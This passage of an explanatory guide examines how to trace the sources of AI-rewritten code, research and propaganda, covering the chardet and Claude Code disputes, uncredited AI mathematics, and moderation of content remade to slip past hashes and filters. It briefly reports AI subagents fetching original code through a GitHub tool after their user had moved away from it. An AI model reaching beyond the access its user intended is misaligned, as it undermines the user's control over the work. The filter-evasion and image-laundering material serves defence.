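Blanchard's strongest argument is that the new program has a different architecture. The old program ran dozens of "probers" in parallel, each of which examined the text byte by byte and kept a running score for its own encoding. The new program passes the text through twelve stages in sequence, each of which either gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates. It is 41 times faster and has about 4,000 lines of Python, compared with some 293,000 in version 6.0.0, most of which were generated tables. A straight translation would be unlikely to change the program this much.

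He also compared the new design with encoding detectors from Mozilla, Google and IBM, and found that they too check for simple markers first, discard impossible encodings and then score the rest statistically. These detectors show how much resemblance to expect without copying, as the other outlets' reports did in the water-contract case. IBM's is a less independent example because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet.

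Comparing code with one suspected source can't show whether it was copied from another. The maintainers of charset-normalizer, a rival library, say that chardet 7 took two of their main ideas without acknowledgment, including a method of measuring the similarity between encodings "with the same algorithm and threshold". They also say that Blanchard trained and tested the new version on files from their project. They have an interest in the dispute, and copyright doesn't protect ideas, but an examiner should follow up a detail like an identical threshold. Blanchard's comparisons with old versions of chardet could not have revealed such a match.

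On the evidence so far, Blanchard has the better copyright argument. Pilgrim's point about exposure shows that copying was possible, and the transcripts show that some probably took place, but a plaintiff also needs protected expression that survives in the new program. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current GPL and LGPL, said in a comment quoted by Willison that nobody had identified any such expression. Meeker thinks this analysis is probably right. Reading the original during development doesn't necessarily make the new program infringing either. In *Sony v. Connectix*, which Blanchard cites, Connectix had copied Sony's BIOS while developing its product, but an appeals court found fair use because the finished product contained no infringing material.

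Much of the anger concerned the name. Corbet suggests that far fewer people would have objected if the same code had been published as a new module called "detectchar". Keeping the name gave every user the faster version automatically, but it also put a new license on a module they had known for years under the old one. Meeker treats the name as a trademark matter, and it has no bearing on whether the code was copied.

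### The Claude Code leak

The Claude Code case began with secret code. Claude Code is the program developers use to give Claude programming tasks, and it is separate from the model itself. On March 31, 2026, a security researcher found that Anthropic had published a release containing a source map, a file for decoding a program's compressed code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the source map exposed over 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that this was "human error in release packaging, not a security breach".

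Anthropic sent takedown notices to GitHub, where most of the copies appeared, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners ask a host to remove infringing material. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including one main copy of the leak and every repository in its network of forks, or linked copies, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). This treated a link between repositories as evidence of copying, and the false positive rate was very high. One developer lost a fork that contained no leaked code, only his edit to a small instruction file. According to Gregg and Koustenis, thousands of legitimate repositories were affected. Anthropic soon narrowed its claims to just under a hundred, as heise's *Claude Code Leak* reports.

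Meanwhile Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, had used OpenAI's Codex to write a Python version, claw-code, overnight. It collected over 100,000 stars on GitHub in a day. Its makers called it a clean-room rewrite and stressed that it contained none of Anthropic's files. We would expect that of any port from TypeScript to Python, so it is weak evidence that the code was written independently.

The label "clean room" doesn't fit claw-code. WaveSpeed's *What Is claw-code?* uses the term but also says that Jin worked "by reading the original harness structure" and reimplementing its patterns. Gregg and Koustenis say that the leaked source went directly into the AI system. In both accounts, the writer of the new code, whether human or AI, had access to the original. Blanchard's rewrite was much closer to a clean room, though he doesn't claim the term. In an interview for elvex's *He rewrote chardet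 with Claude. The internet blew up. Here's his take* (2026), he said that Pilgrim's original translation from Mozilla's code was "definitely derivative".

Whether the same is true of claw-code depends on how closely it follows the original. If Codex translated the TypeScript module by module, claw-code probably kept the free choices that matter in the comparison step. If Codex took only a general scheme, such as how an agent divides up tasks and checks its work, filtration would remove most of what the two programs share. An examiner would have to compare the code, since neither the exposure nor the change of language settles the question. The fact that claw-code is still on GitHub doesn't settle it either, because Anthropic aimed its notices at direct copies.

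Anthropic might also have to show which parts of the leaked program people had written. The U.S. Copyright Office said in January 2025 that works generated mainly by AI, without meaningful human authorship, can't be copyrighted. Gregg and Koustenis note that Anthropic's lead engineer had said publicly that Claude Code wrote all of his recent contributions to the program. The same rule casts doubt on any copyright in chardet 7, and Blanchard later replaced its MIT license with 0BSD, which places no conditions on users, to avoid that problem.

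#### Trade secrets are a separate claim

To win a trade-secret claim, the owner has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. The owner doesn't have to show similar wording or structure. In *Altai*, the appeals court held that the rewritten program didn't infringe copyright but sent the trade-secret claims back for further proceedings.

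The difference matters for claw-code because a trade secret can protect a program's general design, which filtration removes from a copyright claim. The leak also exposed unreleased features and security logic. But Anthropic itself published the code by accident, and people made more than 40,000 forks of it, which could weaken a trade secret claim. Gregg and Koustenis say that the outcome would depend on how good the company's precautions were overall and how quickly it acted. Pilgrim could not make a trade secret claim about chardet, because its code had been public since 2006.

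Feeding code to a model can also breach a contract or license, regardless of the output. An employee who pastes a supplier's confidential program into a chatbot may have breached a confidentiality agreement with the supplier even if he discards the output.

### Records that support or defeat a claim of independence

The most useful records are those made during the work. For a rewrite by a model, they include the specification, the full prompts, and a complete list of the files and web pages that the model and its subagents opened. Blanchard's transcripts damaged his original claim, but they also make his revised account far more credible than a bare denial, because anyone can check which files Claude read and when.

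The order of events can help rule out a suspected source. If the detection engine was finished on February 25, a file that the subagents read on February 27 can't have shaped it. Programmers can set the date on a commit themselves, so an examiner should confirm such dates with a third party where possible, for example by checking a hosting service's record of when the code arrived.

She should look at what the model could access as well as what its user told it. Blanchard had pre-approved only git commands and had moved his work away from the folder with the old code, but the subagents then got `universaldetector.py` through a tool connected to GitHub. To keep a model away from public code, its user has to cut off its network access to that code, and even then the model may have seen the code in training.

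A similarity report is more useful when it names the tool and its version, prints the matching passages, and includes controls. Blanchard's report does all of this for versions that everyone agrees are derived. Running the same tools on chardet and an independently written detector would also have given a control for code that was not copied.

Some records would sink a claim of independence, or come close:

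- a prompt that contains the original source code, or a specification that follows its internal organization without a technical reason
- errors, unused code or odd constants that appear in both programs and that no outside standard explains
- messages that ask the model to change the code until a comparison tool stops flagging it

Messages of the last kind would show intent, which a comparison of code rarely can. Lawyers have begun to use chat records in this way. In November 2026, Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued over trade secrets that it says a former senior engineer took to a rival. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports that Dorsia alleges he planned his departure on a Claude account the company was paying for, and that Claude warned him he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him. No court has tested these claims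 yet. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that some companies now document what their engineers contribute to AI-written programs, so that they can show human authorship later.

### What has happened since

Neither the chardet dispute nor the claw-code dispute appears to have led to a lawsuit, a settlement or a court ruling. Gregg and Koustenis reported that nobody had sued over claw-code as of April 8, 2026. In *chardet 7.7.0*, released on October 18, Blanchard (2026) still uses the 0BSD license and says that the new versions aren't derivative.

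The closest appellate decision came in September 2026, when the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a suit that anonymous programmers had brought against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant. According to Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove*, the court held that Copilot creates new code rather than copies stripped of their notices. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the court also said the programmers had failed to give proper notice of a theory based on what goes into an AI system. The decision therefore offers little guidance on cases where someone gives a model a particular program and asks for a new version.

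Some developers have changed their licenses without waiting for a ruling. In November 2026, Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's newer Macs, moved from the MIT license to the GPL, a copyleft license. *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026) reports that makers of commercial clones had taken unfinished code from the developers' personal repositories, and that some had rewritten code with AI tools to hide the borrowing. The MIT license requires anyone who copies a substantial part of a program to keep its copyright notice, so clones that dropped the notice may already have breached it. The GPL gives the developers a stronger claim against anyone who distributes a derivative without its source code. It won't help against a rewrite that a court considers independent, and code released earlier remains available under the MIT license.

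## Finding the source of ideas in research and mathematics

A paper can reuse another paper's idea without copying any of the wording, facts or structure that an editor would compare in two news articles. For example, it can keep every step of a method but change the vocabulary, notation and field of application. Papers can also resemble each other innocently, because people who work on the same problem read the same papers and try the same obvious next step. Shared errors, which were good evidence in the water-contract story, are often missing in mathematics because a computer-checked proof has no logical errors to share.

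Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a dispute over an idea is usually about academic credit. Researchers are supposed to cite the work they build on and to search for work they may have missed. Someone who independently rediscovers a published result should still cite it after learning of it. An examiner may therefore only need to show that the idea appeared first in the source, unless the source was unpublished, in which case the examiner also has to show how the idea could have reached the later author.

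### Mapping a method onto earlier work

The examiner starts by listing the new method's steps in plain terms, without any invented names. Then she looks for an earlier method with the same steps. Suppose an AI-written proposal describes "Community Echo Sensing", a way to predict flu outbreaks, and she remembers an older paper about pharmacy sales (both are invented):

| Step in the proposal | Step in the older paper | Common in the field? |
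|---|---|---|
| Record each district's "demand pulse" | Count daily sales of cough medicine in each district | Yes |
| Remove the "background rhythm" | Subtract the usual sales for that weekday | Yes |
| Join the districts in an "echo web" | Link districts by the number of commuters between them | No |
| Sound an alarm when an "echo" returns within six days | Warn when a rise in one district recurs in a linked one within six days | No |

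All four steps match, although the two documents share almost no technical terms. The first two steps are weak evidence because most systems of this kind would include them. The commuter links are much better evidence, and so is the six-day limit if nothing about flu requires it. As with news articles, she should also check for a third source, in this case an earlier paper that used commuter links.

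Next she asks the older paper's authors which steps they recognize. They know the method best, including which parts they borrowed themselves, but they also have a stake in the answer. Finally, she checks whether the older paper was available to the model in time, through its training data, the prompt or a search.

### Thirteen experts and fifty AI-written documents

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, used much the same procedure to measure how often AI-written research borrows its methods. They gave 50 documents to 13 experts in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, wrote 36 of them as new proposals on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what AI could do, including ten papers by an automated system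 called The AI Scientist.

Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. When an expert gave a document 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity, they emailed the authors of the suspected source and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. The final scores were:

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Checked by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step for step | 9 | 7 |
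| 4 | Much of the method comes from two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Clear similarity, but no exact match | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 | 0 |

The headline figure of 24% counts the 12 documents that still scored 4 or 5 after the source authors replied. Including the six whose source authors could not be reached raises it to 36%. The table implies that source authors lowered the score below 4 in six of the 18 cases they checked, so even an expert with a specific source to compare was too harsh about a third of the time. At that rate, about four of the six unchecked cases would stand, and the share would be 32%.

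The study had no comparison group of human-written proposals, so it can't show that models borrow more than people do. Telling the experts to expect plagiarism may have raised the scores they gave, as Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge, but the experts also had limited time and probably missed some sources. The study also doesn't establish how the borrowed methods got into the proposals. The program that produced the 36 new ones first retrieved relevant papers for the model to use, so the source may have been in the prompt rather than in the model's memory.

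One of the published examples proposed a way to estimate how confident a language model is in its answers. The proposal matched a 2023 paper step for step, and that paper's authors agreed that it did. It used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had read the same proposal without noticing the match. They were rating its novelty and feasibility and had not been asked to find a source.

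### Why plagiarism software missed the borrowing

The program that wrote the proposals has its own plagiarism check, which discards only about 1% of its output. Every document that scored 5 had passed a check of this kind. Gupta and Pruthi also ran two outside tools on the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, never found the source, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million academic papers, listed it once.

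To find out where detection fails, they had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, deliberately plagiarize 480 papers. (Claude refused.) They then tested whether models could recognize the plagiarism:

| What the detecting model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 89% | 89% |
| The proposal and an academic search engine | 51% | 69% |
| The proposal alone | 1% | 33% |

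Turnitin and OpenScholar caught none of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. Finding the source is evidently the hard part, since both models usually recognized the borrowing when given a proposal together with its source. But all the test proposals were plagiarized, so the 89% is a true positive rate. The test could not measure false positives, and a model that called every pair of papers plagiarism would have scored 100%.

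Newer models with better search tools would probably do better. The winning program in the 2026 PAN contest found most of the sources, though under easier conditions. For now, an examiner should use software to suggest possible sources and should not treat an empty result as a sign of originality.

### Published work without credit

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by its new model, Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says each solves or substantially advances a long-standing open problem. One result, on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions, broke a 48-year-old barrier, according to Murtagh's *OpenAI cracks the hidden math* (2026).

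Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says that OpenAI effectively plagiarized him. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that OpenAI's proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper. Miller calls the company's behavior deliberate and says it points to research misconduct.

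His complaint makes two claims that need different evidence. Anyone with the expertise can test the claim of priority by comparing the two papers, and Howlett reports it as fact. The claim that OpenAI acted deliberately requires evidence of what its staff knew, which a missing citation doesn't provide. No university, journal or other body appears to have found misconduct.

Another of the ten results proves that some mathematical groups lack soficity, a property that would allow simpler groups to approximate them. Its key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, both co-authored by Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. The complaint in this case was mainly about OpenAI's publicity. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. But the company's announcement,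 which it later corrected, said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

In November a group of outside experts reached a similar conclusion about another OpenAI proof. The proof establishes that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, is well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that the earlier work behind the proof "is not properly credited". They had reviewed the material for fair attribution as well as correctness, so their criticism is stronger evidence than a complaint from one aggrieved author. Their statement doesn't name the earlier work, allege misconduct or explain how the ideas reached the model.

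The committee's review also showed how little a computer-checked proof settles. The checker confirmed that the argument was valid, but the theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. A proof check also doesn't show who first thought of a step. Douglas and colleagues argue that groups like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period so that they can release it with an assessment. However, they have paused these delays until physicists have discussed the policy openly.

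### Unpublished drafts and the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model produced the proof.

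A day earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had published related results, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had worked on the subject for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15.

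Buckmaster said the two of them had been putting all their drafts into Codex. In the passage Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had used those sessions or trained on them. He was told the model didn't look up user data, but when he asked again about training, he "did not get an answer". He has not accused OpenAI of using the drafts and says he doesn't know whether it did.

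OpenAI says in its published account that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It also says that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. These statements are compatible, because text can enter a training set without any employee reading it. De-identification doesn't help much here, because it removes names, and a mathematical argument is just as useful without its author's name.

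Whether OpenAI could have trained on the sessions depends partly on the type of account. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, while users of personal accounts have to opt out. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, says the rule for personal accounts also covers Codex. The pair's account type and settings would therefore be the first records to check.

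As of September 13, Popular AI knew of no evidence that the model was trained on the sessions, and nobody appears to have published an audit of the training data since. Wu (2026), in *your data never left your computer*, concludes that the dispute proves the person whose work was at stake had no way to check, though it doesn't prove theft.

### Telling the explanations apart

There are at least four ways in which OpenAI's proof could have come to resemble the pair's work, and more than one may be true:

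| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from the drafts | A log shows that a person or agent opened the sessions | Complete access logs show that nobody did |
| Recall from training | The training data contains the sessions, and the model does worse without them | Account settings or data records show that OpenAI excluded them |
| Independent rediscovery | A model that never had the drafts finds the same idea | The proof shares arbitrary details with the drafts and with nothing public |
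| A hint from rumor | Dated messages show that the rumor named the problem or the approach | OpenAI had chosen both before it heard the rumor |

#### Copying from the drafts

The published mathematics gives some evidence against direct copying. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force, whereas OpenAI's agents proved that they can do so without one. OpenAI says the two proofs differ significantly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". OpenAI has an interest in that judgment, but both sets of results are public, so other mathematicians can check it.

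The use of an outside force is weak evidence of copying. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed that approach, and Quanta Magazine says that both teams relied heavily on their work. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The official statement of the prize problem also includes versions with a force, and OpenAI says it assigned different versions to different groups of agents. A detail that appeared only in the private drafts, such as an unusual constant or an unnecessary intermediate step, would be much stronger evidence.

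#### Recall from training

The dates don't rule out training as the source of the idea. OpenAI says it had been training the new model since August 28, nearly two weeks after the breakthrough, and that it switched its agents to a further trained version during the project. The agents' messages don't rule it out either, because an idea that a model learned in training may appear in its working as if the model had just come up with it. It might help to test whether a text was in the training data, or which training documents influenced an output, but outsiders usually lack the access these tests require.

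The most direct test would be to train the model twice, with and without the sessions, and give both versions the same problem. One run of each would prove little, because agents don't succeed every time. Suppose the version with the sessions solved the problem in six of ten runs, and the other in one of ten. If the sessions made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favor would occur about 3% of the time.

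Such a test would be expensive. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion they produced on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, and twenty runs $130 million, not counting the training of a second model. A cheaper version would test only the decisive step of the proof, perhaps on a copy of the model saved before the sessions entered its training data, if they ever did.

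#### Rediscovery and rumor

Rediscovery is more plausible here than it would be for two people who had never met, because the teams used related tools. Buckmaster and Alpöge used both Claude and Codex, and within Codex they worked mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of AI-written proposals on a topic varied only about three-quarters as much as those of human papers. Related models may therefore lead two teams to the same idea even if the teams share nothing with each other.

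The rumor played a part, since OpenAI says it launched the effort on September 1 after hearing that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumor of a bug can now be enough for someone to set agents searching for it. Even if a rumor like that contains no mathematics, a company can conclude from it that a problem may be within reach and worth spending millions of dollars of computing on.

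How much the rumor helped depends on when OpenAI learned the details. The company says it began with all the open Millennium problems and concentrated on Navier–Stokes after its agents solved the Euler problem. It also says that by September 6, when it contacted the pair, the rumor had led it to believe they had solved Navier–Stokes. Dated internal messages would show whether it already believed this when it moved its agents to that problem. Direct copying looks unlikely on the public evidence, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the agents rediscovered the ideas or recalled them.

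### Is unattributed reuse inherent in these models?

Some critics consider any research by a language model to be automated plagiarism. The best argument for this view is that training mixes ideas from millions of documents into the same weights without recording which idea came from where, so a model that answers from its weights alone has no list of sources to consult. Asking it for citations doesn't solve the problem. When Gupta and Pruthi tried this, the models usually named a few well-known papers, and another study they cite found that models without a search tool made up 78 to 90% of their references.

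The usual reply is that human researchers also recombine known ideas. Buckmaster and Alpöge extended the program that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa began, and nobody calls that plagiarism. Howlett describes the soficity proof as ideas pasted together from the literature, but Thom, who co-authored the papers behind its key step, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". People also forget where they read an idea, and some sincerely present it as their own.

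This reply is a convincing defense of recombination, since a new theorem built from old ideas is still new, but it doesn't excuse leaving out credit. Buckmaster named the two mathematicians he had built on and said that one of them deserved a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. A model may be unable to credit its sources reliably from memory, but the people who publish its work can search for each step and show the draft to a specialist. Mathematicians identified the missing sphere-packing citation within days of OpenAI's announcement, so a specialist who saw the paper beforehand would probably have caught it.

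## Handling harmful content that has been rewritten to pass filters

Content moderators mostly need to know whether a post should stay online, but its origin still matters because platforms catch much harmful material by recognizing copies of items their reviewers have already judged. A generative model can rewrite a known item so that it keeps its message but matches nothing on file. A moderator then has to judge the new version on its content, which is slower and leads to more mistakes.

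### What each kind of filter recognizes

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, so that a platform can compare strings instead of files. An exact hash, also called a cryptographic hash, changes completely if anything in the file changes. For example, the standard hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. An exact hash therefore almost never flags the wrong file, but it misses a copy that someone has merely re-saved. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist material, says companies have tended to use perceptual hashes for this reason. A perceptual hash summarizes how an image looks, so near-copies get the same string or a very similar one.

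A keyword list flags posts that contain particular words or phrases. A classifier is a model trained on examples people have labeled harmful or harmless, and it scores each new post.

Suppose an invented extremist group, the Gray Banner, publishes a poster with the caption "Join the Gray Banner and burn the ballots." A very simple perceptual hash divides the picture into nine squares and measures the brightness of each from 0 to 255. It then writes 1 for every square that is brighter than the picture's average and 0 for every other square:

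| Version of the poster | Brightness of the squares, row by row | Average | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 30, 20 / 40, 200, 50 / 180, 190, 170 | 100 | 000 010 111 |
| Re-saved, slightly brighter | 32, 41, 30 / 52, 211, 60 / 190, 203, 180 | 111 | 000 010 111 |
| Redrawn as a cartoon | 210, 200, 90 / 190, 60, 70 / 180, 190, 30 | 136 | 110 100 110 |

The re-saved copy has the same hash as the original, although every brightness value has changed. The cartoon's hash differs in five of the nine places, which is about what two unrelated pictures would give. If the cartoon also has a new caption, such as "Old friends are meeting on election night. Bring matches," a list containing "Gray Banner" won't flag it either. The next table adds a news report and assumes that the platform's software can read captions:

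| Post | Exact hash | Perceptual hash | Keyword list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original poster | Match | Match | Match | Probably flags it |
| Re-saved copy | No match | Match | Match | Probably flags it |
| Cartoon with the new caption | No match | No match | No match | May flag it |
| News report, "Police arrest three in Gray Banner plot" | No match | No match | Match | May flag it |

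Tech Against Terrorism's warning that AI-made variations could make hash-based tools obsolete seems too strong, because people will keep uploading the originals, which these tools can detect with little computation. The organization has hashed 213,512 pieces of content for its own list, according to its *Understanding hash list sizes*. Reviewers can also add each new version to such a list, but a model can generate versions faster than reviewers can assess them.

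### What a classifier gains and costs

A classifier can flag the cartoon even though no reviewer has seen it before. But it can also cause many wrongful removals, because nearly all posts on a large platform are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's million daily posts are harmful, and that its classifier catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 harmful posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so 92% of its flags are wrong. A stricter threshold might catch 70% with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier would then flag 700 harmful posts and 999 harmless ones, but it would miss 300 harmful posts instead of 100.

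If the platform removed every flagged post automatically, it would delete more innocent posts than harmful ones at either threshold. It would do better to use the scores to decide which posts its reviewers read first. The looser threshold would still give them 10,890 posts a day to read and the stricter one 1,699, so the choice depends partly on how many reviewers the platform can pay.

### Extremist propaganda in new versions

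The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, has documented remakes of known propaganda. Its report *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) describes a six-month study of AI-made videos that glorify jihadist attackers. The researchers found 150 on TikTok, from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total. Many were new, such as videos of attackers dancing or sitting in a football stadium. Others were cartoon versions of official Islamic State material. One account posted 25 anime versions between June and August 2026, which together had more than 137,000 views.

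The anime versions seemed to get past moderation, but ISD couldn't tell why. The hashes may not have matched, as in the toy example, or a classifier trained on real footage may have given cartoons a low score. Too few people may also have been checking. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* blames cuts in platforms' moderation for the group's success online. The study doesn't compare how long originals and remakes stayed up, so it can't show how much the remaking helped.

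The researchers found the videos with ordinary searches for attackers' names and for hashtags. This is encouraging for moderators, because propagandists who want an audience have to make their work possible to find. After the researchers had watched five of the videos, TikTok began recommending more. Moderators can use the same searches and recommendations to get from one remade item to the accounts that post and share it. Of the accounts ISD identified, 42 were still active on September 2, but all were gone by September 8, the day it published its findings.

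### CopyCop and the hidden publisher

A rewritten news article may be harmless in itself, and the deception may lie in who publishes it. CopyCop, which other researchers call Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news sites. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by the security company Recorded Future, describes twelve sites that had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. The company found that the network used models to rewrite and translate articles from Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French newspaper La Croix and others, often adding a political slant. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new sites in 2025.

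Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied 22,889 articles from 2023 on DCWeekly, an older site in the same operation. Until September 20, the site copied other outlets' stories word for word and replaced the outlets' names with its own. Its operators then began using a language model, and searches for snippets of the site's text found nothing. The researchers could still match many stories to their sources because they contained the same facts, people and quotations, appeared on the same day and used the same images. One story ended with a notice that a language model had written it and that it might not reflect the views of Fox News.

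DCWeekly's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the site began using AI to write articles. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had dropped just before the switch, but they can't rule out that other changes at the same time contributed to the increase. In a survey experiment, the articles written with AI were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

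#### Linking the sites to each other

Investigators got much of their evidence from careless publishing. More than 90 articles on one CopyCop site still included the instruction to rewrite them with a conservative slant. Some image files had Russian names that Recorded Future traced to headlines on the Russian site Gazeta.ru. Leftover instructions are good evidence that a model rewrote an article, but they don't identify the operator, and a careless local newspaper could also leave them in.

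Recorded Future connected the twelve sites through features that rewriting doesn't change, including shared security certificates, hosting, page designs and invented journalists. Exact hashes fail on rewritten articles but work well on these features. In Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia*, hashes of a style sheet, the file that controls a page's appearance, linked a fake TechCrunch site to earlier CopyCop sites. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) also used website forensics, combined with social media analysis, to examine 45 campaigns against Armenia. A shared host or a popular page template is weak evidence by itself, because thousands of unrelated sites may use it.

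A hack later supported the attribution. John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia whom Recorded Future had named as the operator, denied in 2024 that his sites were part of a Russian operation. In November 2026, hackers published data from his computers. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, reports that the data confirms funding by a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. The data also contains proof-of-payment documents for the fake sites, sent by a man whom earlier media reports place in Russian military intelligence. Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, adds that it includes a simulation of Dougan's program for mass-distributing AI-assisted articles. The data is incomplete and came from an anonymous source, but reporters spot-checked it, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that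 appears in it.

#### What to act on

Most of the rewritten news seems to be camouflage. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, six had carried the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news. In June 2024, Recorded Future had found that the network's new AI-generated content got little or no amplification on social media.

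The harm comes from the fabricated stories. In July 2026, a fake Iranian military video threatening an Armenian data center got more than 1.6 million views, over 1.4 million of them from a single account's post. A moderator who judged CopyCop's articles one at a time would pass most of them as ordinary news, so it makes more sense to act on the whole network, including the accounts that promote its fabrications.

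The company that runs a model may have evidence that a platform lacks. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI disrupted Russian and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT and fake journalists to plant propaganda in real outlets. But CopyCop's operators now probably run their own models, in which case no outside model provider can notice the misuse.

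Chatbots can also pass on propaganda when nobody asks them to rewrite it. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little mainstream coverage. Each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers, often without rebutting them. The topics were chosen to be difficult, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. A user who pastes such an answer into a post launders the claim without knowing where it came from.

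### Real images made to look generated

Someone can also pass a real photograph through an image generator that reproduces it almost unchanged but adds the statistical traces of a generated image. A person who holds a photograph of real abuse could then claim that it shows no real person, and a moderator who trusted a detector might believe the claim.

*When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2024) tested laundering, in which an image is passed through a generator, on 1,081 photographs of faces. A detector trained to separate real images from generated ones labeled most of the laundered copies as generated. The label was correct in the narrow sense that a generator had produced the file, but it doesn't show whether the scene was real.

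The researchers then used two detectors in sequence. The first, retrained with laundered examples, separates real photographs from everything a generator produced. The second separates laundered photographs from images generated from a text description. It correctly identified 94.8% of the laundered photographs and mislabeled 2.9% of the fully generated images as laundered, with an AUC of 0.994. Resizing, which many platforms do automatically, made the second detector less reliable.

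The two detectors can still mislead an investigator. The first flagged 5.7% of untouched photographs as generated. The second would then label those photographs either "laundered" or "fully generated," and both labels would be wrong. The study also covered only near-identical copies from generators available in 2024.

Laundering also reduced the accuracy of a test that identifies the camera model behind a photograph, from 96% to between 39% and 57%, depending on the generator. A random guess among the 28 camera models in the test would be right only about 4% of the time, although Mandelli and colleagues compare the lower accuracy to random guessing. Some trace of the camera evidently survives, which might give an investigator a lead but would be poor evidence in court.

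A moderator should therefore not close a case just because a detector flags an image as generated, especially if someone in the image may be in danger. Because a laundered copy looks much like its source, a perceptual hash may still match it to a known photograph. Other photographs of the same place or event can also show that the scene was real, and so can the original file, particularly if it has a signed provenance record from the camera.

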